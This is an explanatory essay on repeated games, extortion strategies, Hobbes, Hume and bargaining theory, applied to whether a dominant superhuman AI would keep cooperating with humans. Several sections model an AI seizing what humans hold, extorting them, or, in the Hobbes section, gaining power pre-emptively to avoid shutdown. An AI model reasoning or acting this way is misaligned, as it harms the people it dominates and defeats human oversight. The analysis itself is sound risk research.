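# Cooperation under extreme inequality of power, and whether superhuman AI would end it

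## What the claim says and the games it rests on

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of its best-known results explains why self-interested people cooperate when no authority makes them. When people deal with one another repeatedly, a victim of cheating can retaliate or stop trading with the cheat, and that prospect makes it in people's interest to deal honestly. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that this explanation holds only while each side can punish the other, and that an AI strong enough to defeat everyone would have no retaliation to fear.

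The argument has three steps:

1. Cooperation pays because the other side can answer cheating later.
2. Such an answer needs *power parity*, a condition in which each party, alone or with allies, can impose serious losses on any other.
3. Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all tasks, could end that parity by gaining *dominance*: the ability to defeat all other parties combined, at little cost and little risk.

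*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the claim bluntly. It argues that humans have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so a promise it made while it was weak gives it no practical reason to share anything. A footnote connects this to the theory of repeated games, saying that the game is over when one party becomes powerful enough to betray the other without a realistic chance of later retaliation. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion without assuming the AI is hostile. It argues that human preferences would stop mattering simply because humans could no longer enforce them.

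These steps need different kinds of support. Anyone can check on paper that cooperation is worthwhile when the other side can retaliate against cheating. The claim that retaliation requires equal power is an interpretation of the mathematics, which supports it less firmly than it seems to. The claim that AI would become dominant is a forecast. Superhuman ability would not guarantee dominance, because an AI could outdo people at nearly every task and still be one of many systems of similar strength.

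### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, either to cooperate or to defect (in plain terms, to cheat). The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs, in points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
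| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A scores more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B, so two players who choose sensibly get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain from free trade, but each does better by keeping its own barriers, whatever the other does.

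The order of the payoffs matters more than the particular numbers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting against a cooperator, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating against a defector. Axelrod adds that mutual cooperation must also beat taking turns at exploiting each other (in the table, 3 points against an average of 2.5). The players need not be selfish, because the payoffs already include everything each player cares about, including the other's welfare. Two charities with incompatible causes could face the same table. An AI that cared enough about people would be playing a different game, because its payoffs would be different.

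### What repetition changes

Repetition helps only if the players do not know when the game will end. If they know it lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because nothing follows it. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation between fully rational players therefore requires an uncertain end, as García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

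The continuation probability, w, is the chance that another round follows. Axelrod uses the same symbol for how much a player values the next round compared with the present one, so a low w can mean either that the players will probably not meet again or that they care little about the future.

The condition for cooperation is easiest to derive in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, with b larger than c. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c.

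Now let one player use tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying whatever the other player did last. Someone who cooperates with this player throughout collects b − c in every round, which is worth

(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − w).

Someone who always defects collects b once and nothing after that. Cooperation does better when (b − c) / (1 − w) > b, and multiplying out leaves

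**w > c/b.**

Defecting once saves c now but loses b in the next round, if there is one, so it leaves a player worse off on average whenever wb is larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation holds as long as w, the chance of another round, is above one third. At w = 1/2, steady cooperation is worth 4 and steady defection 3. At w = 1/5, cooperation is worth only 2.5, while defection is still worth 3.

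Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The best reply to someone who always defects is still to defect, however likely another round is. In this respect the repeated game resembles a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives payoffs of 3 each for the joint hunt and 1 each if both go after hares. If only one goes for a hare, he gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner he trusts to hunt the stag, so the only difficulty is establishing that trust. The repeated donation game has the same structure when w = 1/2. Two tit-for-tat players get 4 each, two permanent defectors get 0 each, and a permanent defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets 3 and leaves the other with −1.

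In the *snowdrift game*, two drivers are stuck behind a drift and must dig their way out. Each would prefer that the other did the digging, but would sooner dig alone than stay stuck. Each driver's best choice is therefore the opposite of the other's, and a driver who can convincingly refuse to dig gets out without doing any of the work. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) find in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* that inequality of power makes cooperation harder to sustain in both the donation game and the snowdrift game.

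### Axelrod's tournaments

To find out which strategy works best, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs and had every program play every other, with the payoffs in the table above. Fourteen entries and a program that chose at random took part. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry, and it won. Axelrod circulated the results and asked for new entries, and 62 arrived from six countries. This time the players did not know how long a match would last. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. Axelrod concluded that it succeeded because it never defects first, answers a defection at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the other side does, and is easy for an opponent to work out.

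The result proves less than its fame suggests. Axelrod himself showed that when w is high enough, the best strategy depends on the one the other player uses. It is best always to defect against a player who always defects, but never to defect against one who will retaliate for ever after a single defection.

Later work has narrowed the finding further. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the entries running on modern computers and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate rule by Otto Borufsen won most of the others. The field suited tit-for-tat, since the entrants knew how the first tournament had gone and their programs cooperated 75% of the time on average. When each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat fell below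 tenth place among the original entries. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, without errors, Borufsen's rule was the best of the originals, in 16th place. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) likewise conclude that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs.

García and van Veelen have a more general result that matters more for the argument about AI. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do equally well, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, permanent defectors can invade by exploiting them. García and van Veelen show that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be undermined in a similar way, so populations should cycle between cooperation and defection. Even among perfect equals, then, the ability to respond to cheating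 does not guarantee lasting cooperation, so the cooperation that a powerful AI would disrupt was never entirely secure.

### The society inside the model

Cooperation in these games depends heavily on the rules. The same two players meet repeatedly, recognise each other and remember what happened. Neither can leave or get rid of the other, which Axelrod lists among his conditions, so each can still cooperate or defect on every move. They cannot make binding promises. In the textbook donation game, each can also hurt the other by the same amount, because each can withhold a benefit worth b.

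That last assumption is only a convenience. Axelrod says the payoffs need not be symmetric, or even comparable, as long as each player ranks the four outcomes in the order that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. One of his examples is a journalist who gets inside stories from an official and in return presents the official's policy argument favourably. They exchange different goods and may gain very different amounts, but each can still give the other a reason to cooperate. So the mathematics does not support the idea that only equals can cooperate, and step two of the argument cannot be derived from the iterated prisoner's dilemma alone.

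The better candidate is the rule against removing the other player. *Seizure* means ending the repeated game by disabling the other side and taking what it holds, and the payoff table doesn't include this option. A player who can do this can choose which round is the last. The reasoning about w treats the end of the game as a chance event that affects both sides, so it no longer applies to that player.

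Axelrod also left out police, courts and third parties who might warn others about a cheat, because he wanted to know whether cooperation could arise without the strong government that Hobbes had thought necessary. Actual societies have all of these. A weak person rarely has to face a strong cheat alone, and coalitions can be equally powerful even when no two individuals are close to equal. Leaving these protections out therefore makes the model a poor guide to how much inequality cooperation can survive. An AI that could defeat any single country might still have to face the others, so dominance has to mean the ability to defeat everyone combined.

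### Power and peace

At least two kinds of power matter to the argument. *Power to hurt* is the ability to take or destroy what another party has, and *power to benefit* is the ability to give or withhold something. A small country with the world's only mine of a useful metal may have very little power to hurt but great power to benefit, while the reverse is true of an armed robber. Colnaghi and colleagues define power broadly as asymmetric control over another person's outcomes, but they build their model on the power to benefit. Other researchers they cite have studied differences in how effectively people can punish.

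In the donation game, players can help each other but cannot hurt each other. The worst a player can do is give nothing, so someone who stops giving in return loses the other's future help but is then no worse off than if the two had never met. The argument about AI, however, is mostly about the power to hurt: humans could not punish a superintelligence, so it would not keep its word. Losing the power to punish does not by itself remove the reason to cooperate expressed by w > c/b. That reason would disappear only if people also had nothing left that the AI wanted, or if the AI could take what it wanted by force at less cost than trading for it.

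We should also distinguish three outcomes. *Peace* is the absence of fighting, whatever the cause. *Submission* is the absence of fighting because one side obeys. *Fair cooperation* is exchange on terms that either side could refuse. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave him alone lives in peace, but an observer who looked only for violence could not tell whether he had agreed to the payments freely. Repeating the game does not prevent such one-sided arrangements. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, a high enough w allows any achievable pair of payoffs to arise in equilibrium, provided that both players get at least what mutual defection would give them. This includes splits in which one side takes nearly all the gains.

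Optimistic forecasts can blur these outcomes. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability that pursues goals its makers or users do not want. The essay predicts that such an AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Its reason is that agents with conflicting goals, both across species and among human groups, have frequently settled into arrangements short of catastrophe. The prediction may be right, but an AI that avoids or ignores people is at peace with them without cooperating, and an arrangement short of catastrophe can still involve a good deal of submission.

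### Humans facing AI, and humans who have it

The argument can also concern two different relationships. The first is between humans and AI, where the question is whether an AI with its own goals and the ability to defeat humanity would keep any bargain with people or leave them anything. The second is among humans who have AI. Even if no AI broke a promise, a government or company with an obedient superhuman AI might gain dominance over everyone else, who could then no longer retaliate if it cheated.

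An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is no threat to the owner but may be a considerable threat to the owner's neighbours. Several such AIs of about equal strength, each serving a different country, might keep those countries about equal in power while leaving citizens with much less influence over rulers who no longer needed their labour.

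## How the mathematics changes when one player can dominate

The donation game assumes that both players have the same benefit to give, that neither can injure the other, and that neither can end the game. A dominant player would break all three assumptions. Each affects the mathematics differently, so relaxing them one at a time makes it easier to see what threatens cooperation.

### When one player has less to give

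Colnaghi and colleagues keep the cost of helping at c for both players but make the benefit unequal. Help from the high-power player is worth (1 + α)b, and help from the low-power player is worth (1 − α)b, where α measures the inequality of power and runs from 0 towards 1. The two benefits still add up to 2b, so a larger α changes only how that total is divided.

The strong player therefore gives a lot and receives little. What it stands to lose by cheating is the help it receives, so (1 − α)b takes the place of b in the condition for equals, w > c/b. The strong player cooperates when

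**w > c / ((1 − α)b).**

The weak player's condition has 1 + α in place of 1 − α and is easier to meet, so cooperation depends on the strong player. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the values that Colnaghi and colleagues use in most of their examples, the figures are:

| α | Strong player's gain per round | Weak player's gain per round | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
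| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

At α = 0.6, the strong player gives up 0.4 in return for help worth 0.4. Beyond that point it loses on every exchange, so more exchanges cannot make up for the loss.

This result depends on two simplifications, which weaken its support for the idea that cooperation needs rough equality. One is that helping has the same cost for both players. The strong player's condition for cooperating depends on its own cost but not the weak player's, so if its cost were 0.04 instead of 0.4, it would cooperate at α = 0.6 whenever w was above 0.1. A very capable AI might need little effort to do things that people value highly. Colnaghi and colleagues cite a study by Hauser and colleagues in which very unequal endowments prevented cooperation on a common project, but promoted it when the rewards of cooperation were also unequal.

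The other simplification is that both players must help in every round. Suppose that at α = 0.6 the weak player helps every time and the strong player only every other time. The strong player now gains 0.2 a round on average and the weak player 0.4, so both do better than they would without a deal. An arrangement like this exists whenever (1 − α²)b² is greater than c², which with these numbers means when α is below about 0.92. Cooperation can therefore continue well past the level of inequality at which helping in every round stops benefiting both players.

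In the snowdrift game, players with fixed power need the same w for full cooperation as in the donation game. Colnaghi and colleagues also studied people whose power varies between encounters, so that everyone is strong about as often as weak. They found a stable strategy of cooperating with equals and superiors while exploiting inferiors, which did best when w was low or moderate. Under this strategy, the weaker driver digs while the stronger one waits. People gain from this custom because they are excused from digging when they are the stronger driver. A permanently weaker party might still have to dig, but it would never be excused.

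Because power in this model is only the power to benefit the other player, the high-power player gains less, 0.1 per round compared with the other player's 1.1 when α = 0.5. A high-power player who could also make threats would presumably demand a better deal.

### What threats do to the terms

The folk theorem rules out any deal that gives a player less than their *guaranteed minimum*, the payoff they can secure whatever the others do. Game theorists call this the minmax or minimax payoff. It is the payoff from the player's best reply when the others act to make that payoff as low as possible. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it equals the payoff from mutual defection.

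*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a short proof that sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable payoffs above these minimums. Everyone keeps to the agreed arrangement until someone breaks it, after which the others permanently hold that player to the guaranteed minimum. A patient player won't break the arrangement, because the gain from one round is smaller than the losses in all the later ones.

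Punishment may also hurt the people who carry it out, so they might not follow through on the threat. With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after any departure, including a failure to punish, and then return to the agreement. Larger groups may have to reward those who punish. Manea points out in the lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2016) that this is impossible if the punisher and the offender always receive identical payoffs.

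In the donation game, the guaranteed minimum is 0 for both players at every level of α. If the strong player can also inflict a loss of h on the weak player in any round, by accepting some loss itself, the weak player's guaranteed minimum drops to −h, while the strong player's stays at 0.

This makes tribute possible. Take b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5, as before, and let h be 2. The strong player demands help in every round, gives none, and punishes each refusal with one attack in the following round. A weak player that refuses once saves 0.4 now and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one. Complying is therefore better for the weak player whenever 2w is greater than 0.4, that is, when w is above 0.2. The general condition is w > c/h, which is the familiar w > c/b with the threatened harm in place of the withheld benefit. The prospect of meeting again can enforce tribute as well as trade.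 If the weak player complies, no attacks occur, and the strong player receives 0.5 a round while giving nothing. Its threat is believable as long as it would lose less by attacking than by letting a refusal pass and losing tribute.

This outcome is only one of those the folk theorem allows. Lowering the weak player's minimum adds unfair equilibria without removing any fair ones, so a strong player that expects fair exchange, and whose partner expects it too, may have no reason to depart from it. Fair deals disappear when the *strong* player's guaranteed minimum rises. If it could take 0.25 a round by force whatever the weak player did, it would never settle for less, so an arrangement that gave it only 0.1 would collapse. It might still agree to help every other round, which would give it 0.3 and the weak player 0.35. Who gets what then depends on bargaining and expectations, which the theorem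 does not cover.

### When the strong player can end the game

Everything so far assumes that both players are still there in the next round. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, a player who cheats faces being "minimaxed forever after", but seizure removes the player who would carry out that punishment.

A simple condition, which is an illustration and comes from no published model, sets out the strong side's choice. It keeps the peace if

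**g / (1 − w) ≥ pV − K.**

Here g is the strong side's gain from peaceful dealings in each round, so the left-hand side is the value of continuing them. On the right, V is the value of what the strong side could seize, p is its chance of winning, and K is the cost of fighting. Dominance means p is close to 1 and K is small.

Suppose the strong side gains g = 3 from trade in each round, the chance of another round is w = 0.99, and victory is worth V = 1,000. Peace is then worth 3/0.01 = 300 to the strong side. If it has an even chance of winning and its losses from fighting would be 300, an attack is worth 500 − 300 = 200, so it keeps the peace. If its chance of winning is 99% and its losses would be 10, an attack is worth 990 − 10 = 980, so it attacks. The gains from trade and the chance of another round are the same in both cases.

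The weak side doesn't need equal power to be safe here, only the ability to impose serious losses on its opponent, alone or with allies. Even with a 99% chance of losing, it would be safe if it could inflict losses of 690 or more, because the opponent's expected gain from war would then be at most 990 − 690 = 300. A side that is certain to lose may still be able to impose serious losses, as a state with a few well-hidden nuclear weapons could.

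The value of the prize matters as much as the chance of winning it. Even if victory were certain and used up no resources, the strong side would still keep the peace as long as V was no more than 300. V counts only what is still useful after a conquest. A conqueror can take over mines and power stations, but may get much less out of people who had been working willingly. A dominant player can seize what it wants, but whether it has a motive to do so depends on what it would lose. Proposals to keep the peace with powerful AI through trade and law are mostly attempts to make g large.

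A longer future does not protect cooperation as it did in the ordinary repeated game. Suppose the prize of 1,000 is a flow of 10 a round, which is worth 10/0.01 = 1,000 at w = 0.99. If w rises to 0.999, peace is worth 3,000, but the prize is worth 10,000, and an attack with even odds and a cost of 300 is worth 4,700. The case that was peaceful at w = 0.99 therefore ends in war. A patient player cares more about future trade, but it also cares more about owning everything in the future, and a one-off cost of fighting matters less to it. The exception is a war that puts the attacker's future at risk, because K then grows with w too. That risk would restrain an evenly matched player far more than a dominant one.

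The weak side could also try to buy peace. If the flow of 10 a round is everything it produces, it could deter the dominant attacker by handing over 9.8 and keeping 0.2. The calculation leaves out any concern the strong side has for the weak side's welfare and treats p and K as fixed. In reality power shifts, and either side may then break a promise to keep paying or to stay peaceful.

### Extortion without superior force

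A player can take most of the gains from cooperation without any advantage in strength. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. Strategies that do this are called *zero-determinant strategies*, after the determinants in the proof. Some set the opponent's score to a chosen value. Others, called extortionate, keep the extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple, χ, of the other player's surplus.

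Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a recipe for the donation game, assuming that it goes on indefinitely. The extortioner never cooperates after the other player has defected. After the other has cooperated, it cooperates with probability

(b + χc) / (c + χb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, the extortioner returns help with probability 0.6. A victim who always cooperates therefore earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 a round, while the extortioner earns 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.4, three times as much. If the victim cooperates only half the time, the scores drop to 0.4 and 1.2, in the same ratio. The victim does best by always cooperating, although most of the extra gain goes to the extortioner. When χ = 1, the strategy becomes tit-for-tat.

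The players in this example are equally powerful. The extortioner's advantage is that it sticks to its rule while the victim adapts. A victim who understood the situation could refuse to cooperate until the terms improved. Adami and Hintze (2012) observe in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that this turns the encounter into a version of the ultimatum game. There, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Refusal would lower the victim's payoff by 0.8 a round and the extortioner's by 2.4. So an unequal split need not reflect unequal power, and a player with the power to refuse may still fail to use it.

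Extortion does badly when strategies compete in a population and the successful ones spread, because extortioners meet each other more often as they become more common, and two extortioners earn no more than two permanent defectors. Adami and Hintze tested a related case with Axelrod's payoffs. They matched a zero-determinant strategy that holds its opponent to 2 points a round against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant player won every contest, by about 2.45 points a round to 2. But Pavlov players earned 3 points a round with one another, while zero-determinant players earned only 2, and Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting mixture they tried.

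*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that evolving populations favour generous zero-determinant strategies instead. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation, while an extortioner claims the larger share of the gains. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortioners did well only in populations of about ten or fewer. These findings concern particular sets of competitors. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* and found none that performed well in all of them.

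Extortioners fare much better if they can avoid exploiting one another. Adami and Hintze gave their zero-determinant players a tag and had them cooperate with anyone who carried it. These players could displace permanent defectors once they made up more than a fifth of the population, although Adami and Hintze expected opponents to evolve ways around the tag. Hilbe and colleagues got a similar result with two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Hosts never play against other hosts, so extortionate hosts avoid the penalty for playing other extortioners of their own species. When the microbes evolved faster than the hosts, the hosts learned to extort them and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

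Humans and AI systems would be two populations in this sense, and copies of one AI might well recognise each other, so the failure of extortion in a single mixed population gives little reason to expect it to fail here. It is less clear which side would be the extortioner. In the host model the *slower* side wins, because the faster one keeps adjusting to it, and human institutions are likely to change more slowly than software. But an AI that understood this could decline to adjust. An extortioner also has a reason to keep its victim cooperating, since it benefits from what the victim contributes, but that reason would vanish if it could gain more by seizing what the victim has.

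### Protection by third parties

The models above have only two parties to each exchange. In a larger community, someone who mistreats a helpless person may face consequences from everyone else. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, used this possibility to defend the view that justice is a set of rules people follow because everyone gains. Critics object that such rules would leave out anyone with nothing to contribute, but in Vanderschraaf's repeated game, self-interested players protect those people too.

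*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes the version in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*. In each round, a player meets someone new and takes a role at random. A provider produces a good and offers the other person a share. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejection destroys the whole good. An inactive recipient cannot reject the offer and gets whatever the provider chooses to give.

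If the players considered only the current round, providers would give inactive recipients nothing. A rule based on reputation protects these recipients. Any player who has ever offered an innocent person less than half is guilty. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty, and active recipients reject every offer from a guilty provider, however generous. A provider who cheats an inactive recipient therefore has later offers rejected by active recipients, even if the victim cannot retaliate.

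Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, restates the idea as a mutual-aid club. In each period one randomly chosen member falls sick, and the others contribute to a collection. Anyone who fails to contribute loses good standing and gets no help until they contribute again. The club always counts members who can never contribute as in good standing. Sugden notes that the arrangement works only if there are not too many of them.

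For example, suppose the club has ten members, and each contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. A member who skips a contribution keeps that 1 but gets no help if they fall sick before making up for it. If everyone can contribute, a sick member receives 27, and contributing is worthwhile when w is above about 0.36. If two members can never contribute, a sick member receives 21, and w must exceed about 0.45. If six can never contribute, a sick member who can contribute receives only 9, the required w reaches 1, and the club collapses.

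Eriksson accepts that people may follow such a rule once everyone else does, but doubts that self-interested people would choose it. If they could tell who was permanently inactive, they could limit the scheme to those who are only sometimes in need, and the same goods would go to fewer people. Sugden also denies that the relationship is mutually advantageous, since no two people would start a club in which only one of them could ever help. He thinks that people might extend an existing scheme to the vulnerable out of humanity, after which it would be in each member's interest to comply. The game therefore shows that protection of the powerless can be stable, but it gives self-interested people no reason to set it up.

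The rule relies on two penalties to deter a player who is stronger than all the others combined: others will give it nothing when it needs help, and they will reject its offers, which destroys the goods it produces. The first does not deter a player that is never in need. The second works only because recipients have a veto, and a dominant player could keep what it made without their agreement. If it can also take what it wants from other providers, neither penalty deters it and the protection fails.

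Vanderschraaf's rule can still work against a player who would win any fight if that player depends on goods that others must supply willingly, such as skilled work that it could not extract by force. A general refusal to deal with that player would then hurt it. The rule therefore works only if the community can either harm an offender or withhold benefits from it.

The model may be more useful for a world with many AI systems, none of them dominant. Humans could then be like the inactive recipients, unable to punish any AI themselves but protected because the other AIs would punish any that mistreated them. Eriksson's objection would fully apply, since humans would be easy to identify and, if they had nothing left to contribute, the AIs would do better under a rule that excluded humans. An AI that expected to be weak one day might prefer a rule that protected the weak, but it could insist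 on one that covered only AIs.

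## The view that cooperation needs rough equality of power

Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both connected fair dealing with a balance of power. Each considered what would happen if one party became too strong to resist, and neither thought that justice would restrain it. Some writers on AI similarly conclude that an AI that could take whatever it wanted would have little reason to trade for it.

### Hobbes on equality and irresistible power

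In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argues that people without a government are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". He thinks they are closer still in mental ability, since prudence comes from experience and everyone gains about the same amount of experience over time. He describes equal vulnerability more than equal strength, and this comes close to power parity.

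Hobbes expected this equality to lead to conflict. People of similar ability have similar hopes of success, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each also fears the other, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first and master everyone he can "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". Even people content to live within modest bounds have to do this, because others will not stop. Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life incline them towards peace, but they remain in a state of war until a common power keeps them all in awe. Equality therefore gives everyone a reason to want an agreement, but something else has to make them keep it. For Hobbes that is a government, and in Axelrod's model it is the prospect of later rounds.

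In Chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes drops the assumption of equality. Without government, he says, everyone had a right to everything, including a right to rule over everyone else. People gave up that right only because none of them could enforce it against the others, so their safety required them to set up a ruler by consent. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up. He could have ruled everyone at his own discretion, and Hobbes holds that dominion belongs naturally to anyone with such power. Hobbes is explaining God's authority here, and he points out that God answered Job by appealing to His power and not to anything Job had done wrong. But the reasoning applies to any being that nobody can resist.

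Hobbes's irresistible ruler governs and defends people, so the outcome is submission, which may well be peaceful. But the argument doesn't guarantee peace. A ruler who wanted subjects would keep people alive, but one who wanted only their land might not.

Hobbes's passage about striking first may be just as relevant to AI, because in it people seek dominance for safety rather than out of ambition. If an AI were about as powerful as its human opponents and expected them to shut it down, it would have the same reason to keep gaining power until they couldn't. The humans would have the same reason to act before the AI did.

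### Hume on creatures that cannot resist

In *Of Justice*, part of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that people have rules of property and promising only because those rules are useful. He tests this by imagining circumstances in which they would be useless. People wouldn't bother to divide up goods if nature supplied everything in abundance, or need to bind each other with promises if everyone cared about others as much as themselves. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever might save them, and a good man who falls among ruffians arms himself with any sword he can reach, no matter who owns it.

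Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, because breaking its rules would never harm us. The creatures could own nothing and would hold their possessions only by our permission, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what we did.

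Hume's creatures cannot hurt us, and they cannot withhold anything either, because whatever we want from them "they must instantly resign". Workers who could quietly do a bad job, or who had a skill that nobody could extract by threats, would not fit this description. Hume's conclusion is therefore about a party that can neither hurt the stronger side nor withhold benefits from it, which is a much worse position than just being weaker.

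Hume then describes another way justice could stop being useful. If each person could survive and reproduce alone, and never dealt with anyone else, nobody would have a reason to show restraint. An AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories might come close to this self-sufficiency, even if people could still damage it. Hume also says that justice spreads when separate societies find it convenient to deal with one another, and he does not require them to be equally strong.

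Hume's real examples are less reassuring than his theory. He says that people stand in this relation to animals, and that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them. The Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", though in his theory humanity was supposed to restrain them once justice no longer did. His third example is women, whom men in many countries had reduced to something like slavery. Men have enough force to keep up this tyranny as long as they stay united, but Hume thinks women are commonly able to break up the alliance. A group's dominance can therefore depend on its unity, and a weaker party may be able to win over some of the group's members.

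In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Annette Baier notes that Hume's earlier *Treatise* gave only two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The *Enquiry* adds a limit on inequality, and she believes that thinking about men and women led him to it. She also doubts that the weak must always fall outside the rules, since adults make laws that give rights to children, who have no say in them. Baier suggests that, on the most charitable reading, Hume means that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong. This version is easier to defend as a claim about behaviour because it allows that the strong may sometimes treat the weak well.

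### Bargaining from unequal positions

Most parties are neither equal in power nor helpless, and they can bargain. What they agree on depends partly on what each would have without an agreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism calls the "no agreement position". Contractarians, who explain morality or government as something people would have reason to agree to, disagree about where the bargaining should start.

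In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) contrasts three starting points for bargaining. The economist James Buchanan (*The Limits of Liberty*, 1975) starts from what the parties would have if they didn't cooperate, including the results of any coercion they found worthwhile. The economist John Harsanyi starts from the threat point, where each side does what would most improve its bargaining position, even if that also harms itself. Gauthier rejects both and requires a starting point at which nobody has gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the *proviso* and traces it to John Locke's rule that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

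An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two neighbouring farms each grow a crop worth 10 a year if the other leaves it alone. The strong farm can raid the weak one and carry off 6, but it spends 2 on weapons and the weak farm spends 2 on defence. Without a deal, the strong farm has 14 and the weak farm 2. The strong farm could also threaten to burn the weak one instead of robbing it, which would leave the strong farm with 8 and the weak one 6 in debt. If they make peace and share equipment, they produce 24 between them. For simplicity, assume they split equally whatever the deal adds to their starting positions.

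| Starting point | Strong farm starts with | Weak farm starts with | Strong farm ends with | Weak farm ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taking advantage (Gauthier) | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Result of conflict (Buchanan) | 14 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Threat point (Harsanyi) | 8 | −6 | 19 | 5 |

No raid or fire takes place under any of these agreements, but under Buchanan's and Harsanyi's the strong farm still profits from being able to start one. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* explains that Gauthier objects because he thinks a fair procedure gives an impartial result only when it begins from an impartial position. In Gauthier's view, people already have certain rights when they start bargaining, whereas in Buchanan's theory rights come from the bargain itself.

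If the strong farm cares only about its own crop, it will refuse Gauthier's terms, because it gets 12 under them and 14 by raiding. An equal division would beat raiding only if cooperation added more than 8 to the two farms' combined output, instead of 4. Gauthier argues that self-interested people have reason to respect the proviso, but only insofar as they expect to benefit from cooperating with one another. Buchanan's starting point is a better guide to what a self-interested strong party would accept, though the proviso may be a better standard of fairness.

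Buchanan's approach also leads to Hume's conclusion. If the strong farm could take the whole crop every year without effort or loss, it would start with 20 and the weak farm with nothing. The weak farm would then get only 2, half of the 4 that cooperation adds. If the strong farm could produce that extra 4 without its neighbour, the weak farm would have nothing to bargain with.

### The objection from the vulnerable

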